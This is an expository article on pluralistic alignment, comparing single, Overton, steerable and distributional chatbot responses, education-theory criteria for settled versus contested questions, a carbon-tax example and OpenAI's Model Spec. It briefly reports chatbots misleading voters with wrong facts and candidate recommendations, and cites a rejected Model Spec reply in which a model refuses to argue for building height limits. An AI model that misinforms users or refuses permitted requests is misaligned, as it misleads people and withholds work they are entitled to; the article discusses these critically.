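# Matching Forms of Pluralistic Response to Question Types

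## Four ways to answer a question

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that deals with disagreement among the people an AI system serves. People disagree about many of the questions they ask chatbots like ChatGPT, such as whether a tax is fair, how to settle a quarrel with a landlord, or what their neighbours think of a new road. A chatbot can reply in four ways. It can state one conclusion as correct, set out the range of reasonable answers, write from a perspective the user has chosen, or give each answer as often as a particular population gives it. The most useful way depends on the question, and a chatbot that misjudges the question can mislead the user even when every sentence it writes is true.

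Proposition G, on San Francisco's ballot of 3 November 2026, would have let cars back onto a two-mile stretch of the Great Highway, a coastal road that voters had closed to cars in 2024 to make a park. At 10 p.m. on election night, 62.98% of the votes counted were against it, according to KQED's *San Francisco Votes to Keep Cars Off the Great Highway, Again*. The residents who live closest to the beach were divided over the road. An undecided voter might have asked a chatbot how long the closed stretch is, whether to vote for Proposition G, what the best case is for bringing the cars back, or what people near the beach think. A reply that suits one of these four questions would be odd or misleading for the others.

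Some voters do use chatbots this way. In the Marketplace radio segment *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), correspondent David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on a California ballot with 14 propositions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had asked chatbots for 2026 election information, most of them about candidates or issues. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and also recommended candidates. These failures differ because a question about voting rules has a right answer, while reasonable voters disagree about which candidate is best.

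### Definitions

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named and defined three of the four forms in *Position*, and researchers still use those names and definitions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) keeps their division, as does Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 70 works available by mid-October 2026. In the 2024 paper's notation, x is a question, y is an answer and M is the model, so M(x) is the model's response to x.

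The definitions use two categories of answer. An answer is *correct*, and belongs to the set C, if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable*, and belongs to the set R, if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety. Under both definitions, either evidence or agreement is enough, and theorists dispute which should decide when the two conflict.

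From the second category comes the *Overton response*. The name borrows from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window is

W(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R },

which is to say, all the reasonable answers to x. A model is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x). The equals sign cuts both ways, since a reply fails if it leaves out a reasonable answer and also if it lets in an unreasonable one. A single message can qualify, provided that it brings the whole set together.

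A *steerable response* needs a second input, an attribute a, such as a culture, a school of political thought or a particular value. The model returns M(x, a), and the reply is faithful if it is consistent with a or follows from it. Someone has to specify a, so a chatbot that guesses a user's politics from earlier messages and tilts its answer accordingly is not giving a steerable response. Recent surveys differ slightly on how to classify personalisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* includes it under steerable pluralism, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring problem because predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider population.

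For the *distributional response*, fix a group of people G, the reference population. The model matches G if, for each answer y, it is as likely to give y as G is. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, the right side is the probability that a human in the reference group g gives it, and the sign between them is "approximately equal" (researchers score the gap with several measures of distance). This is a property of many answers taken together. A person who asks once and gets one sampled answer sees one opinion and learns nothing about the spread. Researchers can recover the spread by sampling the model repeatedly, by reading off the probability it assigns to each option, or by asking it to state percentages, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these three quantities as interchangeable.

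The 2024 definitions do not separately define the fourth form, the *single answer*, but category C supplies a definition. Where a question has a correct answer, the model states it as correct and offers no rivals. A reply counts as a single answer because of its structure, whatever its tone. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how chatbots interpret ambiguous social situations, found that 63 of 72 responses used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but were still built entirely around one favoured reading. A user would be wrong to take these hedges as a sign that the reply treats the possibilities evenly.

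### Proposed uses

Sorensen and colleagues propose Overton responses mainly for advice. Chatbots often give confident but inconsistent advice, which sways people's later judgements, whereas a reply that weighs several views should encourage people to deliberate. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest Overton responses for writing mathematical proofs, where a user may want several approaches, and for helping people check AI output. Steerable responses would suit customised help with writing, brainstorming, creative work, and mental health support that follows chosen therapeutic values. Distributional responses would suit researchers who simulate populations, test surveys before giving them to real respondents, or study the internet as a record of culture. The paper advises against distributional responses where a company needs tight control over what the system writes, as in customer support.

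The paper's experiments compare language models before and after alignment training to see whether training moves their answers away from the spread of human answers. They do not compare the forms with one another in any of the uses above, so the claim that each form "applies in a different domain" is an informed suggestion. Domains are also a loose guide to which form suits a question. For example, a parent who asks how much paracetamol a child of a given weight can take is seeking advice, but wants one number.

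The paper describes problems with each form. An Overton response based on a badly drawn window makes weak positions look more credible than they are. As one remedy, the paper suggests stating how much support each answer has, which language models at the time did poorly. Steering by a broad label, such as a nationality, can stereotype the people it describes. Distributional output repeats common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. It also requires someone to choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a general chatbot with users everywhere.

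One reply cannot always satisfy two forms at once. For example, a distributional model must sometimes reproduce an unreasonable view that some of the population holds, but an Overton response must leave it out.

### One question in each form

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the pluralistic forms with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" They give three positions: expand them broadly (A), expand them with exemptions (B), or keep current access (C). The positions and the shares attached to them below are invented for the example.

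An Overton response sets out A, B and C with the reasons for each. Wu and Bodhwani would test it with two fractions. Coverage is the share of human-supported positions that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's positions that have human support. Suppose the reply gives A, B and a plan to ban all cars from the city, which nobody in the reference set supports. It includes two of the three supported positions, so coverage is 2/3, and two of its three positions have support, so validity is also 2/3. A reply that lists A, B, C and three unsupported schemes has full coverage but a validity of only 1/2. Validity therefore keeps a model from looking more pluralistic just by listing more positions.

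For the steerable form, the condition in the example is to prioritise access for people with limited mobility. M(x, a) has to explain and apply that priority. Position B looks like the natural result, with exemptions for disabled drivers and vehicles carrying disabled passengers, but C could follow from the same priority if exemptions work badly in practice. Sorensen and colleagues anticipated that a precise ethical framework may leave one faithful answer to a moral dilemma, while a population used as the condition may still disagree within itself. A reply passes if it keeps to the condition, even if most residents would reject its conclusion.

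In the distributional form, a model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who hold it. In an invented example, 50% of people hold A, 30% hold B and 20% hold C. If a thousand people asked the question of a model that matched these shares, about 500 would get A, 300 would get B and 200 would get C. A model that always answered A would fail, even though A is the most common view, because it would never give B or C.

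The choice of population matters as much as the arithmetic. In another constructed case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size favour an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model gives each group the other's probability. The model's overall figure of 0.5 is correct, but its figure for each group is off by 0.6. For a street closure, the two groups could easily be the people who live beside the road and everyone else in the city.

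A single answer would be "yes, the city should expand them", which would satisfy half of the invented population. But nothing in the example makes A correct in the sense of category C, so a flat "yes" presents a choice among values as a matter of fact.

A related factual question, such as "How many car-free streets does the city have now?", calls for a single answer. A range of perspectives on the number wouldn't help the user, and a spread of residents' guesses would only show what residents believe. The chatbot may need to explain what it counts, since some cities close a street only at weekends, but once it has settled that, there is one figure to report. Similarly, a question about the length of the car-free stretch of the Great Highway has one answer, two miles.

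### Subject and purpose

Small changes of wording are enough to move the car-free streets question from one form to another.

| Wording | What the asker wants | Form that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Should we expand car-free streets? | Help in weighing a choice | Overton response |
| Argue that we should expand car-free streets. | The case for one side | Steerable response |
| What do residents think about expanding car-free streets? | A picture of opinion | Distributional response |
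| How many car-free streets do we have now? | A fact | Single answer |

In the third row, the spread of opinion has a right answer if the city has polled its residents, and the chatbot can report the recorded shares. Without a poll, the model's shares are an estimate, and the user should know that.

Models respond to this kind of wording. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) asked eight models 104 questions, each in five versions: a neutral request for the model's "take", a request for mainstream expert opinion, a request for the model's own position, a request to map the range of opinions, and a claim that the answer is clear-cut, which the model could accept or dispute. Two AI judges labelled every sentence, and the score was the proportion of sentences giving the model's own stance among those labelled as stance or report. The score fell almost to zero when the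 user asked for either expert opinion or a map of views. It rose when the user asked for the model's own position, by 0.55 over the expert wording for Gemma-3-27B but by only 0.09 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. With the neutral wording, most models scored between 0.27 and 0.48, and they expressed nearly all of this stance without marking it with "I think".

So the wording changes how the models respond, but it is less clear whether those changes are correct. The set included 24 factual questions whose answers should stay the same in substance when the wording changes, since asking for an opinion on a chemical rate law does not make the law a matter of opinion. Liu and Ren did not break the results down by question type or check the AI judges against human labels.

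Sorting questions by subject alone would not solve the problem. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) classified 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recording separately why each user was writing, what about, and in what manner. They note that one of OpenAI's own topic categories, "Practical Guidance", includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. One form of response probably would not suit both. They also found that conversations in which users mainly express themselves had grown from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. Somebody who complains to a chatbot that the closed road has doubled their commute, for example, may want neither a verdict on the closure nor a survey of views about it. The users were paid online workers, so the shares may not hold for the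 wider public.

Sorting questions by whether they have one good answer or several is also too coarse. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used a screening prompt that separated queries with a "single optimal response" from those with diverse and equally valid ones. That would separate "how many" questions from "should we" questions. It would presumably still group "should we" with "argue that", although a response to the first should give the range of views and a response to the second should give only one of them.

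To choose a form, a chatbot therefore needs information about the question's subject matter and the asker's purpose. The subject matter affects whether a question is *settled*, meaning that evidence or argument supports one answer, or *contested*, meaning that more than one answer is reasonable. Many questions are *mixed*. For example, whether car-free streets are worthwhile depends partly on measurable effects on traffic and trade, and partly on how much a resident values quiet over convenience. The asker's purpose affects what the chatbot should do with the answer or answers. Wording is imperfect evidence of purpose, because a resident deciding how to vote, a teacher preparing a debate and a planner testing a questionnaire could all type "Should the city expand car-free streets?" and want different things.

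A chatbot shows *false balance* when it presents rival answers to a settled question as if they had comparable support, and *overconfidence* when it gives one answer to a contested question as if the question were settled.

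## Theories of what makes a question settled or contested

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct or reasonable if either evidence or agreement supports it. The two usually support the same answer, but not on whether vaccines cause autism. Tillson (2017) writes in *When to Teach for Belief* that experts no longer regard this question as open, but that the world's population has not converged on their answer.

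Under the 2024 definitions, "no" is the correct answer because researchers have tested the claim and the evidence is against it. But "yes" is a reasonable answer wherever enough people believe it, so a model that returns the whole Overton window has to include it. The definitions can make two contradictory answers correct if researchers have verified one and an overwhelming majority believes the other. Before modern astronomy, agreement alone would have made "the sun goes round the Earth" a correct answer.

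The paper offers some ways around this. It introduces reasonable answers for queries with no single established correct answer, so a developer could look for a correct answer first and build a window only if there is none. That would keep the autism claim out, provided that verification takes priority over agreement. But one of the paper's methods for building a window starts with a survey of a population's answers. The developer groups similar answers, then narrows them by polling people about which are reasonable, setting a minimum level of support, or applying some other filter. Unless the filter draws on evidence, popularity determines which answers remain.

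Teachers face a similar choice. They teach *directively* when they present one view as true, and *non-directively* when they explain several views without promoting any. These correspond roughly to a single answer and an Overton response. Tillson argues that the difference has to show in what teachers do, whatever they intend. For example, a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" as wrong, but not "blue is nicer than pink". Philosophers of education have proposed three main criteria for deciding which questions to teach directively.

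### The behavioural criterion

In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed that an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it, whatever the subject. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, says this *behavioural criterion* seems straightforward to apply. A survey is enough to check it, without anyone judging other people's reasons. That might appeal to a technology company that would rather not rule on which political views are reasonable.

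The standard objection is that some people will deny almost anything. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, points out that the Holocaust would count as controversial because a small number of people deny that it happened. Bertucio cites a real example, a 2014 assignment that required Californian 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda.

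A defender of the behavioural criterion, which treats a question as contested when people disagree about it, could require a minimum number of dissenters. Petrovic asks how many people that would be, and any number seems arbitrary. A high minimum would exclude fringe denial in most places, but whether vaccines cause autism would still count as contested wherever the belief is common. The same medical question could then be settled in one country and contested in another. Michael Hand, the criterion's best-known critic, adds that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree teaches pupils to base their beliefs on consensus instead of evidence.

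A claim's popularity still matters when deciding whether to mention it at all. Tillson thinks that teachers should usually ignore a false claim that no pupil believes, since asking whether it is true can create doubt. If pupils believe it, or are close to believing it, the teacher should raise it to correct it. By the same reasoning, the number of people who believe that vaccines cause autism is relevant to whether a chatbot should mention the claim and explain what is wrong with it, but it isn't a reason to present the claim as one of several reasonable answers.

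### The epistemic criterion

Robert Dearden proposed in 1981 that an issue is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. He defined reason as the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of verification that exist at a given time. He was responding to a view of the curriculum, derived from logical positivism, that would exclude moral education, politics and the arts because they offer no certain knowledge. Under his *epistemic criterion*, these subjects can stay in the curriculum because people can argue rationally about questions they cannot settle.

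Under this criterion, the number of people who believe a claim is irrelevant, so whether the Holocaust happened and whether vaccines cause autism are both settled questions. In a chapter that the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, the philosopher of education Robertson calls cases like the vaccine one "expert-public disagreements" and separates them from disagreements solely among experts. The behavioural criterion handles both kinds badly, because it treats questions that experts have settled as open and, if it counts only the general public, misses disputes that only experts know about.

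Hand defended the epistemic criterion in 2008, and Tillson rejects two arguments he finds in Hand's work. The first is that pupils who see a teacher stay neutral in the face of compelling evidence will conclude that evidence does not decide what to believe. Tillson agrees with Warnick and Smith that pupils may instead take the teacher's silence as an invitation to work out the answer, as they do when a maths teacher sets a problem. The second argument is that a teacher can get pupils to believe an unproven claim only by non-rational means, which amounts to indoctrination. Tillson replies that evidence can be good enough to make a belief rational without making it irrational to disagree, as Hand himself accepts for some religious beliefs.

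Tillson's own defence depends on what happens to people who get the answer wrong. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker diagnosed with lung cancer asks his doctor why nobody told him about the risk, and the doctor replies that the smoker never asked. Tillson thinks the doctors have failed morally, because people who know something this important have a duty to pass it on. He therefore limits the epistemic criterion to "momentous" claims, where being wrong or uninformed has serious consequences. This argument applies to chatbots better than Hand's do. A parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe may be about to make a decision, and is unlikely to treat an evenly balanced reply as an exercise.

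Tillson's test for whether the evidence is good enough is consensus among the relevant experts, because teachers mostly know things second-hand and cannot check the evidence in every subject. The same is largely true of a language model that has learned from text. Claims within one topic can differ by this test. Tillson treats the existence of dinosaurs as settled, but not the theory that an asteroid killed them. Warnick and Smith prefer "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher endorses a view, gives reasons for it and invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson objects that using this tone for everything gives pupils as much confidence in the asteroid theory as in the existence of dinosaurs. A chatbot that adds the same hedge to every answer has the same problem.

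Bertucio makes a more fundamental objection, which is that the epistemic criterion needs shared standards of reasoning. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he argues that modern moral debate has none, because people start from premises that they have no common way to compare. On his account, a teacher who rules a moral view unreasonable is only stating a preference, and the most numerous or loudest educators decide which questions are open, which makes the epistemic criterion no different from the behavioural one. Hand answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds that hard to believe given the public arguments over abortion, euthanasia and torture.

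This objection is much weaker for factual questions, and Bertucio allows that Dearden's approach may raise relatively few problems in science. Even for moral questions, the objection may be weaker than he suggests. If careful people cannot agree on what would count as a good reason, that seems like grounds for calling a question contested, and most people would probably apply the epistemic criterion to abortion in this way. The difficult cases are those where one side thinks the question is settled and the other does not. Dearden saw this problem but did not solve it. He asked whether people should vote on it, which would bring back the behavioural criterion, or call in experts, though it is unclear what they would be experts in.

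The epistemic criterion does not make every moral question contested. In *A Theory of Moral Education*, Hand accepts that many moral standards are controversial but holds that some basic ones have a robust justification and that teachers should teach those directively. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) surveys the objections since 2008 and defends the criterion again.

### The political criterion

Petrovic defends a *political criterion*, under which an issue is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy do not entail an answer to it. This criterion has an advantage where the epistemic criterion is weakest. Liberal democracies are committed to equal citizenship, so a teacher can treat racial supremacy as a closed question without first refuting it on philosophical grounds. Most questions about tax or transport would stay open, because people who share democratic values can disagree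 about them.

One limit of the political criterion is that public values can't settle most factual questions. Taken literally, it would make the autism question controversial, since no democratic principle entails an answer. The criterion makes more sense as a test for value questions only, with another test for facts.

The main objection is that liberal values are themselves in dispute. Bertucio sees liberalism as one set of assumptions among several, with no special claim to settle arguments between them. Hand objects that schools which instil liberal values on political grounds rely on legitimate coercion rather than reason, and so violate pupils' autonomy. In a 2013 article that Bertucio discusses, Petrovic draws on the philosopher John Dewey to reply that people always reason within a society, and that a reasonable view is one that helps to solve their shared problems. Bertucio answers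 that this lets society define what is controversial, so it too becomes the behavioural criterion.

A related dispute concerns whether schools should teach only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. Applying it to a chatbot raises a further problem because a chatbot's users, unlike a school's students, live under governments with different public values. A company that applied the political criterion would have to pick one set of values for everyone or vary its answers by country.

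The three criteria give these verdicts:

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Contested | Settled | Outside its scope |
| Is one race superior to others? | Contested | Settled | Settled |
| Is homosexuality morally acceptable? | Contested | Settled, according to Hand | Settled, according to Petrovic |
| Should the country tax carbon emissions? | Contested | Contested | Contested |

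### Questions that change status

Dearden's definition of reason refers to what people know at a given time, so a question can be contested in one decade and settled in another. His example is the far side of the moon. People could once reasonably disagree about what it looked like, but on many points they no longer can.

Moral and political questions also become settled, but it is harder to say when they have. The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied high school social studies teachers in the United States. Bertucio reports that several of these teachers wanted to present the validity of same-sex marriage as a closed question and saw opposition to it as morally equivalent to racism. He adds that opponents saw declaring the question closed as just another move in the conflict.

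Hess and McAvoy favour a "politically authentic" criterion. They think schools should prepare pupils for the consequential debates going on around them, even if some of the positions are irrational. On this view, a question that voters and legislators still dispute is open in class, even if Petrovic would close it on principle. The case for this is that pupils will soon be citizens and will meet these arguments anyway. Hand objects, as he does to the behavioural criterion, that it teaches pupils to treat evidence as less than decisive. A chatbot could meet both concerns by explaining what each side in a live debate believes and saying plainly which of their factual claims are false.

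People can also stop arguing about a question without having answered it. In the journal issue that Petrovic introduces, Richard Hartsell and Susan Harden discuss ability grouping and the resegregation of schools, two policies that have largely stopped causing controversy. They regard this silence as a step backward. Both policies would now count as settled questions under the behavioural criterion, but under the epistemic criterion they would count as settled only if someone had produced a good argument in the meantime.

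A claim can also be known to be true before experts agree on it. Tillson notes that Darwin's theory of evolution may have divided experts at first, and that Darwin could still have known it was true. A non-expert at the time had no reliable way to tell, which is one of Tillson's reasons for waiting for consensus. Language models are trained on text written over many years, so a model's answers may reflect whether a question was settled when most of that text was written. Avoiding this would require information about when the evidence changed, as well as what people have said.

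### Shares of believers and probabilities of truth

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) criticises distributional responses by arguing that if 10% of people believe the Earth is flat, it does not follow that there is a 10% chance that it is. The figures come from a 2022 survey of American adults. A model that sampled its answers to match the survey would tell 80% of users that the Earth is round, tell 10% that it is flat, and say "I'm not sure" to the other 10%.

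It is a mistake to confuse the share of a group g that gives answer y to question x, written P_H(y | x, g), with the probability that y is true, which Wagner and Abend write as p_E(y | x), where E stands for "event". Only P_H depends on the group. If researchers surveyed a flat-Earth society, nearly 100% of respondents would say the Earth is flat, but the probability that it is flat would not change.

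The share of people who predict an outcome can differ from the probability of that outcome, even when nobody is misinformed. Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If a hundred people who know this each have to predict the next toss, all of them should say heads, because that gives each of them the best chance of being right. The share predicting heads is then 100%, although the probability of heads is still 70%.

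Agreement can be evidence, though, which is why expert consensus is a sensible test. Tillson gives the example of a long sum: he would be surer of his result if someone else reached it independently. How much surer depends on how people came to agree. Suppose that three people answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 80% of the time, and that "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If all three say "yes" after checking separately, the odds in favour are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. The share saying "yes" is 100% in both cases. (Tillson adds that full independence is too much to ask, since climate scientists, for example, reached much of their agreement by working together.)

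Wagner and Abend object to sampling even on questions where every opinion is legitimate, because each user hears only one of them. They prefer one reply that reports the whole spread of opinion. For the flat-Earth question, their preferred answer is that most people believe the Earth is round and that some believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence. That would be a good answer to a question about public opinion, but someone who asks whether the Earth is flat or round should be told that it is round.

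None of this counts against using distributional responses to simulate a population, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues proposed. A researcher who wants to predict a survey of American adults needs the 10%. To get probabilities of truth, Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state them in its answer. The probabilities a model assigns to words reflect how people write as well as what is true. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Stated probabilities are often inaccurate too, but Wagner and Abend think better training could fix this without changing the method.

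### Separate standards for values and claims

The criteria so far apply to whole questions, but people who disagree about a question may disagree about values, facts or both. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, reviewed 227 papers and identified 15 concepts that researchers use to describe viewpoints in text. They rated these concepts themselves and arranged them from general ones, such as values and ideologies, which shape a person's views on many topics, to specific ones, such as claims and arguments, which concern particular situations.

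In their closing discussion, Daffara and colleagues suggest that diversity of values and diversity of claims need different standards. Claims and arguments must be factually accurate and logically coherent, as well as represent a range of people. They do not develop this into a test, but one of their examples shows how it might work. A writer who opposes gun control says that a ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens", and they label the values behind this as harm and security. An Overton response on gun control should include people who put security first, but it should not repeat the prediction about deaths unless the evidence supports it.

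This suggests dividing the 2024 definitions between facts and values. For claims of fact, answers would be judged correct or reasonable by the evidence, not by their popularity. For values, wide support would be a reason to include a position, within the limits that Hand or Petrovic would set for views such as racial supremacy.

### A carbon tax

A carbon tax is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel releases. "Should the country introduce a carbon tax?" is a mixed question whose parts suit different forms of response.

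Some parts of the debate over a carbon tax are settled. Burning fossil fuels warms the climate, and a chatbot should say so in a single answer. The tax's effect on petrol prices is mostly arithmetic. Burning a US gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $50 a tonne would add about 44 cents a gallon if sellers passed on the full tax.

Other parts are factual but uncertain. How far emissions would fall over ten years depends on how drivers and companies respond, and the number of jobs lost or created depends partly on what the government does with the money. More than one estimate is reasonable, so the chatbot should give the range and explain why the estimates differ. The range should still be based on evidence, so a poll showing that many voters expect no effect would not extend it to zero.

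People also disagree about value judgements, such as how much to pay now to protect people not yet born, whether a country should act before its neighbours do, and whether it is fair to charge rural drivers who have no bus. An Overton response suits these questions, unless the user asks for one side's case or for the state of public opinion.

The reply to the original question is therefore an Overton response in which every position starts from the same settled facts. One position might be to support the tax out of duty to future generations, another to oppose it as a burden on the poor, and a third to prefer subsidies for clean energy. The response would not include opposing the tax because the climate is not warming, although the chatbot could mention that some people believe this and explain why they are mistaken. Giving that belief equal space would be false balance. Saying that the country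 should tax carbon because climate change is real would be overconfident, since the conclusion also depends on values.

Facts can change which policy a person's values support. A carbon tax might cost a poorer household $300 a year and a richer one $700. If the government keeps the money, both lose. If it returns the $1,000 in equal shares of $500, the poorer household gains $200 and the richer one loses $200. Someone who opposes the tax only because it hurts the poor might support this version, so a good reply would mention the rebate alongside the objection.

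### Can facts and values be separated?

One could object that this sorting is too tidy. Daffara and colleagues hold that all texts project some perspective, even those meant only to report facts. They mention news reports of women's murders, in which writing "dead" instead of "murdered" can shift responsibility away from the killer. Likewise, "a tax on pollution" and "a tax on driving to work" could both accurately describe a carbon tax, but neither is neutral.

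Numerical estimates can also depend on values. To estimate the cost of climate damage, economists convert future losses into today's money with a discount rate. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $370 today at a rate of 1% a year, but only about $7.60 at 5%. The choice of rate depends partly on the factual question of how fast the economy will grow and partly on the ethical question of how much the welfare of later generations should count. A chatbot that quotes one figure for the damage done by a tonne of carbon is assuming an answer to the ethical question, probably without telling the user.

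In this case the chatbot can fix the problem by stating the assumption. "At a 1% discount rate, the loss is worth $370 today" is true whatever anyone thinks about future generations. More generally, a chatbot could ask whether two people with the same evidence but different values would have to give the same answer. They would have to agree on whether vaccines cause autism, but they could disagree on the cost of carbon until somebody fixed the discount rate. A parent's views on medical freedom may bear on whether a vaccine should be compulsory, but not on whether it causes autism.

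The approach works less well for deciding how much evidence is enough. Someone who fears a particular harm may want to act on weaker evidence than someone who fears the cost of acting, and Tillson's own rule for teachers depends on how much is at stake. The approach also does not help a chatbot choose what to include. A short reply on the carbon tax cannot cover every effect, and putting job losses before flood damage involves a judgement about importance even if both figures are right.

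In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory would let pupils make some of these decisions. Writing about same-sex marriage, he notes that scholars disagree about which moral or legal framework to apply, and argues that pupils should investigate that dispute themselves. A chatbot could do something similar by telling users which parts of a question it has treated as settled, and why, so that they can challenge its judgment. Tillson doubts that people without training can judge the evidence on subjects like climate science, and thinks they usually do better to defer to experts. His argument supports deferring to climate scientists on whether fossil fuels warm the climate, but not on how much a rural driver should pay.

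## Published rules for matching answers to questions

AI companies face much the same choice as teachers, and some have published rules for making it. The US government has also set conditions for the models its agencies buy. These documents describe intended behavior, which may differ from what chatbots do. OpenAI released the first draft of its rulebook, the Model Spec, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). Its later *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that models were following the rules better but still had "significant room for growth". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company still admits its models do not fully follow the rules.

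### OpenAI's question types

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to take an objective point of view by default and explains what this means for different kinds of request. The names of the forms in the last column below are not OpenAI's.

| Type of request | OpenAI's example | What the model should do | Closest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Give evidence, stressing the best-supported position | Single answer |
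| Personal preference | An opinion on anchovy ice cream | Chat casually and respect the user's taste | None |
| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Give laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance | Overton response |
| Fundamental rights violation | Should slavery be legal? | State clearly that it is wrong | Single answer |
| Role-play or creative work | None in the list | Comply without imposing an objective view | Steerable response |

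One worked example is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved reply starts with the case for higher taxes, which is that they could pay for public services and that some people think them fair because the rich can afford more. It then gives the case against, that investment might fall and wealth might move abroad. It ends with the point that tax rates involve a balance between revenue, economic effects and ideas of fairness.

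This is an Overton response, but it lacks detail. How much money a tax would raise and how much investment it would deter are factual questions, and economists try to estimate the answers. The approved reply gives no estimates, so a reader can't tell whether capital flight might cancel out 5% of the new revenue or half of it. OpenAI approves of the reply because it covers both the benefits and the counterarguments, and does not ask for more.

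"Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" is worded similarly, but the approved reply is an immediate yes. OpenAI counts it as a violation to call the question complex and mention many perspectives. It says a model should answer plainly when there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", but it does not define a valid perspective. The example does little to clarify this, because almost nobody objects to tall athletes and there is no good argument against them, so the behavioural and epistemic criteria lead to the same answer. A question on which many people hold a badly supported view would have been more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added a year later have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

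The exception for fundamental rights is also clearest on questions that few users will ask in earnest, such as whether slavery should be legal. It is less clear on euthanasia, where both sides appeal to fundamental rights, one to the right to life and the other to control over one's own body. OpenAI treats euthanasia as contested without explaining what separates it from the exceptions.

In some examples, the form of the response depends on the user's purpose. If a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI wants a warm yes and rejects a reply about the work still to be done for marginalised communities. OpenAI labels this user as someone asking for reassurance, although people disagree about how to commemorate a nation's history. The rejected reply might have suited a teacher planning a class discussion of the holiday.

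Requests for advice do not fit neatly into the list. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the model should say that only the user can decide, then ask when their feelings changed. When a user asks whether to buy Acme shares, the model should decline to give a verdict, mention that broad index funds serve most people better, and offer to set out the cases for and against. Sorensen and colleagues proposed Overton responses mainly for advice, but in these examples OpenAI has the model ask for more information, or offer to set out the range of views, before presenting that range.

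Some factual claims are an exception. If a user calmly says that television newscasters can read their thoughts, the approved reply suggests that minds can find patterns in coincidences and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to match the user's thoughts, without saying that the belief is false. The question is as settled as the shape of the Earth, but OpenAI presumably thinks a blunt correction would not help somebody who may be unwell.

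### Requests for one side

OpenAI says that models should generally agree to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion. Its example is a request for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model argues that low buildings keep residents connected to street life and strengthen communities. In the reply it rejects, the model refuses because height limits could prevent sustainable growth. A model that refused for this reason would be responding as if the user had asked for its own judgment rather than the case for one side.

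The part of the approved argument for height limits that OpenAI prints includes no counterarguments. In another example, a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved reply begins by acknowledging that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI gives no general rule for when a one-sided argument needs a warning like this. One possible reading is that the model can leave out opposing opinions, but should not omit a settled fact if the argument would mislead without it.

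Whether a user can change the default depends on its level of authority. Root rules are the highest level, and nobody can override them. The lower levels, in order, are system rules (which OpenAI controls), developer rules, user rules and guidelines. "Developers" are the companies and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models. The objective point of view is a user-level rule, so a user or developer can override it, but only explicitly. A user who writes "argue for a height limit" has overridden it, but a user whose earlier messages lean to the left has not. A hint is enough to override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

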